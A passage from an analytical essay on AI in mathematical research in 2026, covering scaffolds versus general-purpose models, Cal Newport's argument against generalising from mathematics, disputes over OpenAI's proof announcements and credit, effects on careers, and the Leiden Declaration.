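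The DeepMind team then tried the simpler agents on the nine statements that Agent D had settled. Agent A proved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest. The olympiad system and the shared pool had therefore made some proofs cheaper, but none of the nine had required them. The test doesn't show how Agent A would have done on the other 344 statements. The team credited better language models and the compiler's feedback, and saw a wider shift from specially trained systems towards "simple agentic loops".

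Nexus therefore fits Newport's argument poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large, general-purpose model that was not tuned for mathematics. The one part that Google had trained on mathematics proved unnecessary. The compiler did matter a great deal, and running it in a loop is a kind of scaffolding, though a very simple kind.

### How the forecast has fared

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) compares general-purpose models with Nexus on the same problems. DeepMind had tried Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and it had resolved 44 (9%). Adamczewski gave the same conjectures to ordinary language models with a command line, a text editor and a display of their remaining time and money. The models could run Lean and standard mathematical software, but nothing organised their search. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5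 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%.

Each success cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model, and DeepMind's team estimated roughly $10 for Nexus. The Flash model, though part of Google's lighter line, solved fewer problems than GPT-5.5 and cost more per success, at $9 against $6.

Adamczewski also tried a more elaborate agent on 100 of the conjectures, chosen at random. It could delegate work to subagents and keep notes and a to-do list, but it did no better than the plain agent.

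The comparison isn't quite fair to Nexus, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model inside it. But if that explains the result, a few months of progress in general-purpose models helped more than the whole system DeepMind built around Gemini. The conjectures were also mostly obscure, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of them. The results may differ on problems that need a longer search.

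There is evidence that scaffolds can improve the mathematical results models produce. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares several scaffolds with models used without them. The simplest, Rethlas, has one agent write proofs and another referee them. Running on GPT-5.5, it took 44 minutes to find a correct proof of a statement about algebraic groups, after the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro had given a wrong one. Danus, which imitates a research group and keeps a shared record of established facts, took about five days with GPT-5.5 to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to solve. Its successor, Pharos, used GPT-6 Astra to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry, in 20 hours. Without the scaffold, GPT-6 Astra had failed to find one even with an expert guiding it.

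In the two GPT-5.5 cases, a cheaper version of a model with a good scaffold beat a more expensive version without one, which is the best support for Newport's forecast so far. However, Liu helped build these systems and chose the examples, and five days of organised work takes far more resources than a chatbot's answer.

First Proof's second round was more independent. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, the winner was ProofCouncil, a modular university system that solved six of ten problems and beat ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used on its own. Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician at Aarhus, worked on both ProofCouncil and Nexus. The university says that the strongest systems are typically scaffolds around the leading general-purpose models, which would mean Newport was right about the software but wrong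 about what it would contain.

The main results of the second half of 2026 fit the same description, with even larger models. Alpöge used Claude, which Anthropic sells for general use, on both the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. In August, OpenAI credited its ten results to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". In September the company announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous agents did that work, running on an advanced model that the public couldn't use. The October papers came from another internal OpenAI model. (Liu adds a number that bears on the missing denominator: the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a released set of results.)

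A small model tuned for mathematics produced none of these. The scaffolding ranged from a single mathematician conversing with a model to many agents working together, so Newport was more accurate about scaffolds than about the rest of his forecast. He gave no date, and cheap models may yet take over the routine work. *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* (ArXivIQ, 2026) summarises a study in which GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model, used a scaffold to match leading models working without it on software engineering tests. A laboratory that wants to prove a famous theorem will presumably use its best model with its best scaffold.

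### Newport's case against generalising

Newport's objection to the wider claim would survive even if every part of his forecast failed. Put together from his email and the two podcast episodes, it goes roughly like this:

1. Language models do well in mathematics and programming because both have exact notation, clear standards of correctness and plenty of training data. Both also have expert users who will put up with difficult tools.
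2. Since 2024, companies have improved their models mainly one field at a time, by tuning them on questions with known answers and writing specialised software around them.
3. Most work lacks these advantages.
4. A company therefore has to start afresh in each new field, and can't know beforehand how far it will get.
5. So success in mathematics or programming does not predict success elsewhere.

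He illustrates this with two pictures of progress. Many people, he says, imagine AI as water rising over a mountainous landscape, covering harder and harder tasks everywhere at once, an image he found in a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Newport prefers to think of explorers on a river, trying one tributary after another. Programming turned out to be a long one, like the Hudson, but an AI that handles all one's email might meet rapids and shallows within a few miles. On this view, AI's progress in programming is no reason to expect the same progress in every other task.

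OpenAI agrees with much of the first premise. In its announcement, the company calls mathematics a clear testbed for reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check a proof. But the same features make it risky to extrapolate from mathematics to other subjects. A long argument in biology can be logically valid and still reach a false conclusion because it relies on a wrong measurement, an error that a referee can't find by reading more carefully. "Work that survives expert scrutiny" therefore means something different in subjects where part of the scrutiny happens in a laboratory.

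The second premise fits programming better than it fits the unit distance result. On 14 May, Newport gave most of the credit for the recent leap in coding to harnesses, the programs that plan a coding job, call the model and check its work. He had looked at the leaked source code of one, Anthropic's Claude Code, and described a mass of hand-written rules like those in the expert systems of early AI. Six days later OpenAI announced a major result in mathematics, obtained without comparable software. If a model can do that, a new field may not always need its own tools. It might still need its own training, and outsiders don't know what training this model had.

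Newport also relies on two charts. The first, from the evaluation organisation METR, shows the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes at least half the time, measured by how long they take people. By May the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached about 16 hours, or about three hours at an 80% success rate. This curve has risen steeply since 2025. The second chart, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many kinds of test and has risen in more of a straight line. Newport concludes that companies made a breakthrough in programming tools while AI in general improved slowly.

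The charts don't establish that, because they use different units. If the length of task a model can do doubles every few months, a graph in hours curves steeply upwards, while a graph of the number of doublings is a straight line, so the same progress can look explosive or steady. An index that keeps rising across many kinds of test is also slight evidence against the picture of tributaries, though an average can rise even if one subject hasn't improved.

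METR's results support a more modest point, that a well-specified task is easier to hand over than a job, in programming as elsewhere. METR warns that the hours it reports correspond to what a newcomer without background, such as a new hire or a remote contractor, could do in that time, not to what a professional who knows the job does in a working day.

Newport first says in the episode that one tributary being navigable "doesn't necessarily tell you anything" about another, which is hard to deny. By the end, he makes the much stronger claim that METR's chart "says nothing" about AI more generally, which his argument doesn't support. Programming and mathematics aren't separate tributaries, since a proof in Lean is code. Training a model to program probably also helps it with formal mathematics.

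### The streetlight and the money

In his email, Newport compares OpenAI to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He says the company's most impressive results come from the few areas that suit language models. He argues that professional mathematics is among the smallest markets, and that if the model were brilliant more generally, OpenAI would surely have shown it solving problems that earn or save its customers a lot of money.

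This is an argument from silence, so its force depends on how likely OpenAI would have been to announce successes in other fields if it had them. A company with a model that could run an insurer's claims department would certainly want customers to know. But to prove it, the insurer would have to try the model for months, agree to publish the figures and persuade outsiders that the savings came from the model and not from a good year. Checking a proof takes only a few willing experts, who in this case could finish before the announcement. OpenAI therefore had a reason to begin with mathematics whether or not the model was good at anything else.

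Newport thinks language models suit programming as well as mathematics, and programming is a very large business. His episode of 14 May describes it as the profitable use that the industry had spent two years looking for. Professional programmers were paying for these tools. He is right that a theorem about points in the plane, by contrast, earns nobody a fortune, and he suspects that marketing was part of the purpose.

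His challenge has some value as a future test. If models keep succeeding at mathematics for years while nobody can show a comparable result in a hospital or an engineering firm, the lack of such results will become harder to explain.

### Diagnosis and software

Medicine is one of the fields OpenAI named, and health care is an enormous market, so a model that diagnosed patients reliably would meet Newport's demand that AI do lucrative work. Whether it would also refute his main argument depends on how much diagnosis resembles mathematics.

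There is no exact notation for a patient's history, and a doctor has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order. The prompt for the unit distance problem, by contrast, contained everything the model needed to know about the question.

But diagnosis shares two of the advantages that Newport lists for mathematics. Doctors eventually confirm the diagnosis in many cases, which gives researchers an answer to check a model against, and medicine has a huge literature for a model to learn from. If somebody built a successful diagnostic tool, Newport could reasonably call diagnosis another navigable river.

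Each time he made that reply, though, his third premise would cover less of the world's work. If medical diagnosis is enough like mathematics, then finding faults in machines and auditing accounts may be too. The premise remains plausible for work in which nobody can say, even afterwards, what the right answer was, such as deciding what a company should sell.

Software raises a different difficulty, even though AI is strong in that field, because writing code is only part of releasing a program. Someone also has to decide what to build, fit the new code to the old, and test and approve the result. If writing code takes half of a team's time and these other steps take the rest, a tool that makes the writing three times as fast lets the team finish only one and a half times as much.

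The team could also use AI for some of the other steps, which would increase the gain. But even if a program works perfectly, few people may want it.

The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's hopes for biology and medicine. A model might connect two distant lines of research and propose an excellent hypothesis, but someone would still have to test it in the lab, for example by growing cells. Once a person has chosen the question, the step the model excelled at is most of the work in mathematics but a smaller part of it in almost every other field.

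The announcement emphasized, above all, the prospect of AI doing AI research. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI across the sciences, mentions an early example in which papers written by an AI system passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. That is a real achievement outside mathematics. But workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conferences, and machine learning is mostly code and measurable scores, so its results are about as easy to check as those of any science.

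### Ability in several fields and transfer between them

Suppose one model is excellent at both number theory and diagnosis. Its makers may have trained it on each subject separately. They may have made the whole model better with more data or computing power. Or training in mathematics may have given it something, such as the habit of checking a step before relying on it, that also helps with diagnosis. Only in this last case has ability transferred from mathematics to diagnosis.

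OpenAI's argument doesn't strictly depend on skill at mathematics transferring to other fields. If the company had made a better model overall, the unit distance proof would be one result of that improvement, and one could expect others in medicine, even if nothing the model learned from number theory helped treat patients. Newport gives reasons why mathematical skill might not transfer, but his conclusion overlooks that success in mathematics can still predict success elsewhere if both have the same cause. His case is strongest if the model succeeded mainly because of intensive practice on mathematical problems.

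To separate the possibilities, researchers could take two copies of one model, give the first extra training in mathematics and the second the same amount in something unrelated, and test both on medical cases. A simpler check would be to publish the model's scores in other fields alongside its predecessor's. OpenAI did neither when it announced the proof, and the missing scores were one of Marcus's complaints.

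Astra's results in August don't fill that gap. They show that OpenAI was proving theorems with a version of a product it planned to sell for general use. This is good evidence of how OpenAI designs its models, but only indirect evidence of the range of tasks they can do.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the problem is more basic than missing scores. On Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why*, she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The Leiden Declaration objects to using mathematics as a measure of general reasoning. One of Mitchell's cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but gave the right number of taps by watching people who knew the answer. Nobody could have tipped off OpenAI's model in that way, because nobody knew that the conjecture was false. But the example still shows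 that correct answers can mislead people about the ability behind them.

How much the unit distance proof implies about other fields therefore depends on what produced it. Bloom attributed the proof to patience combined with familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Wide reading should help in any subject with a large literature, including medicine. Patience helps most where a failed attempt uses only computing time. A model can try and abandon forty constructions in an evening, but a biologist who tests forty of its suggestions may need years to learn that they were wrong.

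## Press releases and commercial motives

OpenAI had already had to take back one claim about Erdős problems before it announced the unit distance result. Some of the distrust in May 2026 came from that episode, and some came from the company's finances.

### The claim of October 2025

In the autumn of 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney found that ChatGPT could locate a published solution to an Erdős problem that Bloom's catalogue listed as open. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to track down solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Sellke described the ten fairly carefully, as problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5, the company's newest model, had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".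 "Found" could describe a literature search, but "previously unsolved" was wrong because the solutions had already been published.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

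Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had supplied references and Weil had presented them as discoveries. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The careless post proved a poor guide to the technology, since seven months later the company had a real disproof of a far more famous Erdős conjecture.

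It is easy to mistake a problem that has already been solved for an open one. According to Quanta Magazine, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted early on Christmas morning what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. In January a team led by Google DeepMind counted new and rediscovered solutions separately, reporting four problems solved and forgotten solutions to nine others.

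OpenAI handled the unit distance result very differently from Weil's October claim, which he made in a social media post and Bloom later corrected. In May, OpenAI published the proof, the companion paper and an abridged chain of thought together, after outside mathematicians, including Bloom, had checked the proof. Scientific American dates the model's run to about two weeks before the announcement. That is very little time by the standards of a mathematics journal, but the checkers produced a simpler version of the proof and Sawin began improving the exponent.

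That mistake was also unlikely to happen again. Bloom can easily miss a paper on an obscure question in his catalogue, but Alon would hardly have missed a published disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

### The argument from motive

Soon after the announcement, Harris's *About that Erdős problem*, in Silicon Reckoner, discussed the result alongside that week's financial news. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares on the stock market, and SpaceX had just filed for one. Under new Nasdaq rules, index funds would have to buy the three companies' shares shortly after they were listed. People whose pensions depend on such funds would therefore share in the gains and losses from Silicon Valley's bets, whatever they thought of AI.

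Marcus ended his May post with "Caveat emptor, IPO buyers". By then he had moved on from geometry to Anthropic's projected profit and Nvidia's cash flow, so the warning was more about the industry's finances than the proof. In the same post, Newport raised the more specific suspicion that the exercise might be "more about marketing the power of their new model" than about advancing computer-aided mathematics.

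This is in slight tension with his other point, that academic mathematics is a tiny market. But an advertisement doesn't have to show something the customer wants to buy. The mathematician who commented under Marcus's post argued that although there is no demand for pure mathematics outside the profession, it is a "perfect advertising subject" for AI companies because everyone thinks it takes enormous intelligence and some of it is easy to verify.

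Several people have contributed to an argument from motive. OpenAI will soon sell shares to the public, and their price will depend on what investors expect its future models to do. Few investors can read a proof about class field towers, but many will recognise an 80-year-old problem and praise from a Fields medallist. The company therefore has a strong reason to present the result as favourably as it can, and on this argument readers should discount what it says.

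Most of the criticism about commercial motives is believable. OpenAI's own announcement moves quickly from geometry to medicine and engineering, with the sentence "The takeaway is bigger than this particular result." How much to discount for the motive depends on the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the model's abilities will prove useful in medicine, and that a company in OpenAI's position would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. OpenAI's statement should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 54%. The statement is nearly worthless as evidence because of the motive, but the claim is no less likely than it was before OpenAI spoke. The proof needs no discount, because wanting a theorem to be true doesn't help a company write a correct proof of it.

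A coming share sale also gives a company reason to avoid being caught making a false claim, as Weil was. Such a company would probably be careful about claims that experts can check in a week and looser about claims that nobody can check soon. The May announcement roughly fits this pattern, since it states the theorem precisely but is vague about other sciences.

The same suspicion could apply to the critics. Marcus has a newsletter whose readers expect scepticism about AI, but that is not a reason to dismiss his question about failed attempts.

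Harris cares less about exaggeration than these quotations suggest. He ends by deferring to the environmental policy analyst Amanda Ianthe Greene, who asks who owns AI, who controls its use and who profits from it, given that companies built it from everybody's writing and research. Her questions would still need answers if OpenAI's announcement were entirely accurate, and they would probably be more pressing because there would be more to own.

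### How independent the nine mathematicians were

OpenAI chose the nine and contacted them privately, but took no direct part in writing their paper. How much their independence matters depends on what they were vouching for. It matters less for the proof's correctness, because anyone with the training can now read the proof, and a friendly referee could not have hidden a mistake in it for long.

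Newport says that Bloom reviewed "the full model output", but according to Scientific American, no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the train of thought. OpenAI has published the model's final answer verbatim, so the magazine presumably means the much longer reasoning that came before it. If so, Shankar based his impression that the model had a strong taste for counterexamples, and perhaps good intuition, on a text that OpenAI had prepared. He may well be right, but the editing could have removed a lot of unproductive reasoning.

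The nine mathematicians seem to have been free to say what they liked. In the companion paper, Wood warns about all the times AI has wrongly claimed a proof, and Wang remarks that headline results may have "significant ensuing financial implications". Wood was blunter with Scientific American, saying that if a human author had known the closely related earlier work and left it out, "that would be professional malpractice". Harris, Marcus and Newport all based part of their case on what these mathematicians had written, directly or at second hand.

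OpenAI was more selective when it quoted the mathematicians. The main text of its announcement quotes Gowers on the "milestone", Shankar on "original ingenious ideas" and Bloom on the "unseen wonders" that AI may yet uncover. The closest it comes to a reservation is Bloom's "moderated yes" on whether the proof taught geometers something new. The doubts appear only in the companion paper, which most readers of a press release won't open.

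Harris complains that the nine said little about the public debate over AI, though they had an unusually large audience. That week, graduating students booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for talking about AI, and President Trump put off regulating it. The only signs of the debate Harris found in their comments were Wang's question about the social contract, Wood's caution and a parenthesis in which Gowers mentions the environment. He hopes that colleagues "will not be afraid" to join the debate in future.

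The nine may have had reasons other than fear for saying little about commercial motives. Wang says he does not want to comment further on the trajectory of AI, which seems to him to involve physics, materials, society and the environment, and a number theorist asked to check a proof has no particular duty to discuss the stock market. But several of the nine went beyond the proof and gave opinions on what it meant for AI, which OpenAI then used, so they could reasonably have said more about who stood to gain.

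Tsimerman's move to OpenAI, which he announced in July, is more awkward. No report suggests that he was discussing a job there in May, and his praise was no warmer than Alon's. Eight other people also accepted the proof. The move is more of a problem for future announcements, because each mathematician who joins an AI company leaves one fewer expert whom a company can call independent. Alon notes that a number of first-rate mathematicians have left universities for AI companies, partly for the money and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is".

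It also counts in the checkers' favour that earlier AI announcements had not easily impressed them. Litt told Scientific American that this was "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far", setting it apart from months of noisy announcements by AI companies, including OpenAI. Bloom had been surprised that several start-ups, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had given his catalogue so much attention while hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new solutions.

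### Ten results and a disputed one

OpenAI was less careful in August than it had been in May. Its press release of 1 August, which announced ten more results, said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reported five days later that this was false for at least one of the most exciting problems. The proof that non-sofic groups exist combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected the sentence in its press release.

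Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". If he is right, this is a clear case of what the argument from motive predicts. The overstatement was in the press release and concerned the history of the problem, which made the achievement look bigger without affecting the theorem. An investor would not notice it, but a specialist did within days. Thom, whose work the press release had left out, called the new proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

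Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, made a more serious accusation. The paper's new bound on how tightly balls can fit together in high dimensions depends on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the paper presented the argument as original. Miller called this research misconduct and said that OpenAI was ignoring other people's work "in a deliberate way". The missing citation is a real fault, but it is harder to show that the omission was deliberate, and Fournier-Facio's account of the authors' good intentions suggests it was not.

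Specialists also had less time than in May. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that OpenAI's Lijie Chen sent him and a couple of others a write-up that settled a question he had left open in 2016. Yuen was busy, and OpenAI announced the result a couple of days later, before he had looked at it. He presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a version in Lean. A Lean check can replace a referee in confirming that a proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the main idea comes from somebody else's paper, and referees would have been useful for that in August.

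On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the chronology of the dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had worked privately on related problems for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex among other tools. They obtained key results on simpler fluid equations on 15 August and were turning the AI's difficult arguments into readable papers. OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, set its agents to work on 1 September, and had its proof four days later.

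Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked for Anthropic. Their accounts of those conversations differ. In a reply that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to demonstrate the power of its latest model and didn't think very hard about the rest.

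This is a commercial motive, but it has little to do with hype. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the leading laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries. That worry only makes sense if the models are good, because a company whose agents could not prove such a theorem in four days would not threaten someone who had spent a year approaching it. Within days of the announcement, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

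### The October releases

After this, OpenAI took advice from an independent group of well-known researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group published recommendations in late September, and on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

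OpenAI followed only some of the group's advice. The group's first request was that companies stop testing hard mathematical problems on their own models, according to Сизов (2026) in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI said openly that it was still doing so. It published quickly, as the group wanted, but described the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues add that those descriptions are compressed summaries, which OpenAI "spuriously" calls reasoning traces.

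OpenAI was fairly candid about the limits of its release. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, the company cautioned that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes. It counted only 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that by 8 October the company had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. Of the 719 that remained, Lean had checked the main results of 300, or about 42%. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

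Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or the model's design and training, and he thought that such a report would "never pass peer review". He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality at all. He was right about the missing description. He also wrote that nobody knew anything about the failure rate, but within three days Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had posed its model about 4,000 problems.

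Sophie Huiberts, who researches the theory of algorithms, objects to the release even if most of it is right. In *Community and Company*, she argues that whoever proves a theorem takes on a duty to the field, which includes at least explaining which steps are new and which are well known. She says OpenAI publishes its "exhaust" without doing this. She argues that by publishing first, OpenAI also stops its customers from doing it, since an expert who had prompted the same result from a public model would have taken responsibility for writing it up.

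Experts can still write a better paper about OpenAI's theorem, but when a company takes all the improvements, they lose the usual reward for explaining them. Huiberts gives a good example in a footnote. Her most visible paper proved better bounds on running time, mostly with ideas already in the literature, and people valued it because it was pleasant to read. She and her coauthor could hardly have justified the time they spent on the writing if they had not also improved the result.

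OpenAI seems to have heeded some of this criticism. For its release of 26 October, which included the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the new results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that others must convert into understanding. OpenAI also let the experts advise on how to release the three discoveries, and they recommended a different strategy for each.

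That description is much more modest than the one in May, and more accurate for most machine-written manuscripts. It also makes official a division of labour in which the company produces the theorems and mathematicians explain them. Huiberts would presumably say that OpenAI took on the job of explaining when it published. The new approach did not end the complaints. On 5 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) found that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems two months after its first advances.

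### Careers

Some complaints have almost nothing to do with exaggeration. After the 6 October release, Signal Desk wrote that everyone except OpenAI was bearing the burden of checking the results and the effect on careers.

Tasmin fears in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that early-career mathematicians will leave "en masse" within five years, and that the profession will have to clean up "slop mathematics", AI-generated work that people release without understanding it. The forecast is a guess, and weak models can produce slop as easily as strong ones, but mathematicians would be unlikely to leave the profession over tools that didn't work.

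Such fears may not come simply from believing the press releases, since many mathematicians now use these tools themselves and are better placed than most readers to judge the claims. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Part of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase in four months.

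Exaggeration can still do some harm, because young mathematicians' prospects depend on what universities and funders believe about AI. These institutions may cut posts because of a press release, whether or not it is accurate. Better reporting of failures and costs would help with that, but it would not help a doctoral student whose thesis problem is among the 372.

Senior mathematicians have also had to adjust, though they have less at stake. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on them: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." Matt Baker finds AI "a fantastic tool" at his stage of life and has used it to prove new theorems. But in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), he thinks arguing over whether AI is good or bad misses the point. He wants mathematicians to decide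 what they need to protect, and how, before they lose it permanently.

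## The Leiden Declaration and its advice to governments

Baker wanted mathematicians to work out what they need to protect, and the sixteen drafters of the Leiden Declaration attempted something similar. They listed five values of mathematical research and a threat that AI poses to each, and made recommendations to mathematicians, institutions, governments and companies. The advice to governments is headed "Don't believe the hype", which news reports made the best-known part of the document.

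### How the Declaration came about

About sixty people from ten countries attended the Leiden conference, Mechanization and Mathematical Research, in September 2025. Harris (2026) recounts in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that sixteen of them began drafting the declaration at the end of the week and finished eight months later. The declaration is eleven pages long. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden and one of the drafters, told Sloman (2026) in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that no other text of that length had involved so much debate.

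The drafters did not write the Declaration in reply to OpenAI. In Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, Harris says that they had discussed the release date for more than a month before choosing 2 June, and that none of them knew OpenAI's announcement was coming. By mid-June they had collected news stories about the Declaration in ten languages. Nearly every story mentioned the unit distance result, and most began with it, so a casual reader would naturally assume that one had caused the other.

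Editors understandably put the Declaration and the unit distance disproof in one story, as the drafters had encouraged this a little themselves. The Declaration owes nothing to the May result, but Ochigame, one of its drafters, used the result to explain why people needed it. Their press release, which Harris reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026), quotes Ochigame as saying that results such as the disproof raise "deep worries" about closed access, attribution and transparency.

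Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Ochigame's stronger complaint to the New York Times that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or use of computing resources. The complaint is right about the training data and nearly right about the computing, since OpenAI gave no total or price. It is wrong about the prompt, which OpenAI published in full. Readers who relied on newspaper quotations from OpenAI's critics could therefore also be misinformed.

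### Who supports it

The Declaration had more than 130 signatories when it appeared, according to Gizmodo. The news agency AFP counted over 150 professors that day, in a report The Star published as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. Harris reported more than 2,100 on 11 June, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* website showed 2,616 by the middle of the month. By 12 November, the Declaration's *Signatories* page listed 4,440 people, so about three-fifths of them had signed in the first two weeks.

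The signatories are individuals, including students, a school mathematics teacher and a Microsoft employee. The Leiden Declaration's *About this website* explains that organisations can't sign and that their endorsements don't count as signatures. The most important endorsement came from the International Mathematical Union (IMU). Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, said he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* reports that *Nature* also endorsed the Declaration in an editorial.

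Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, called the Leiden Declaration "wonderful". He added that he thinks about his own mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can. Terence Tao also endorsed the declaration, though he had appeared days earlier in an OpenAI video about how its products could support research. Harris told AFP that Tao was very generous, but that it was "not healthy" to keep treating one person as the voice of mathematics. Because Scholze and Tao used AI very differently in June 2026, a document both could support was unlikely to include an assessment of how good AI is at mathematics.

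Gowers attended the conference but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he wrote in late July that this was not so much because he disagreed with it in any concrete way. In September, 25 other Fields medallists issued their own declaration, and Gowers (2026) explained in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* why he had not signed that one either.

### Five values and five threats

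The drafters call their five values characteristic of mathematical research. Each has a corresponding threat:

| Value | Threat from AI |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why a result is true | Arguments that look right but contain errors, in such numbers that referees can't keep up |
| Specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness | Models trained on published work that return its ideas without citing it |
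| Anyone with the training can check an argument, without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Distorted incentives, as competitive research comes to depend on costly commercial systems |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Evaluation by press release |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions, and gain understanding and judgement by pursuing them | A research agenda that follows commercial interests or whatever AI can do |

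The Leiden Declaration warns that proofs in Lean and similar languages can also be unreliable, because the formal statement may not mean what mathematicians think it means. Lean has reduced the danger of unreliable proofs more than the Declaration suggests, because people have to check only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. But few referees are used to checking formal statements, and doing so doesn't help them understand the argument.

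The declaration's complaint about attribution is the same one Wood and Wang made about the unit distance proof. The drafters add the legal complaint that many models rely on data that companies obtained by exploiting licences and access arrangements from before AI, or by violating copyright.

The third value and its threat fit together less well. The value concerns whether people can check a proof, and the unit distance proof easily meets it because anyone can read it for free. The threat concerns who can produce proofs. Mathematicians have never had equal means of doing that, because some have better libraries, more free time and more helpful colleagues. But a student in a poor country could still read the same papers as a Princeton professor and try the same ideas, whereas she can't run a model that OpenAI hasn't released. Isabel Dahlgren, who admires the document, points out in *The Leiden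 Declaration* that even among public models the paid versions are usually much better than the free ones.

The drafters also fear, AFP reports, that mathematicians will crowd into research that suits the new tools and neglect other problems. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the drafting group, told Sloman that commercial interest was leading researchers to "retreat behind closed doors". He gave the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems. The company announced its success in 2024, but more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

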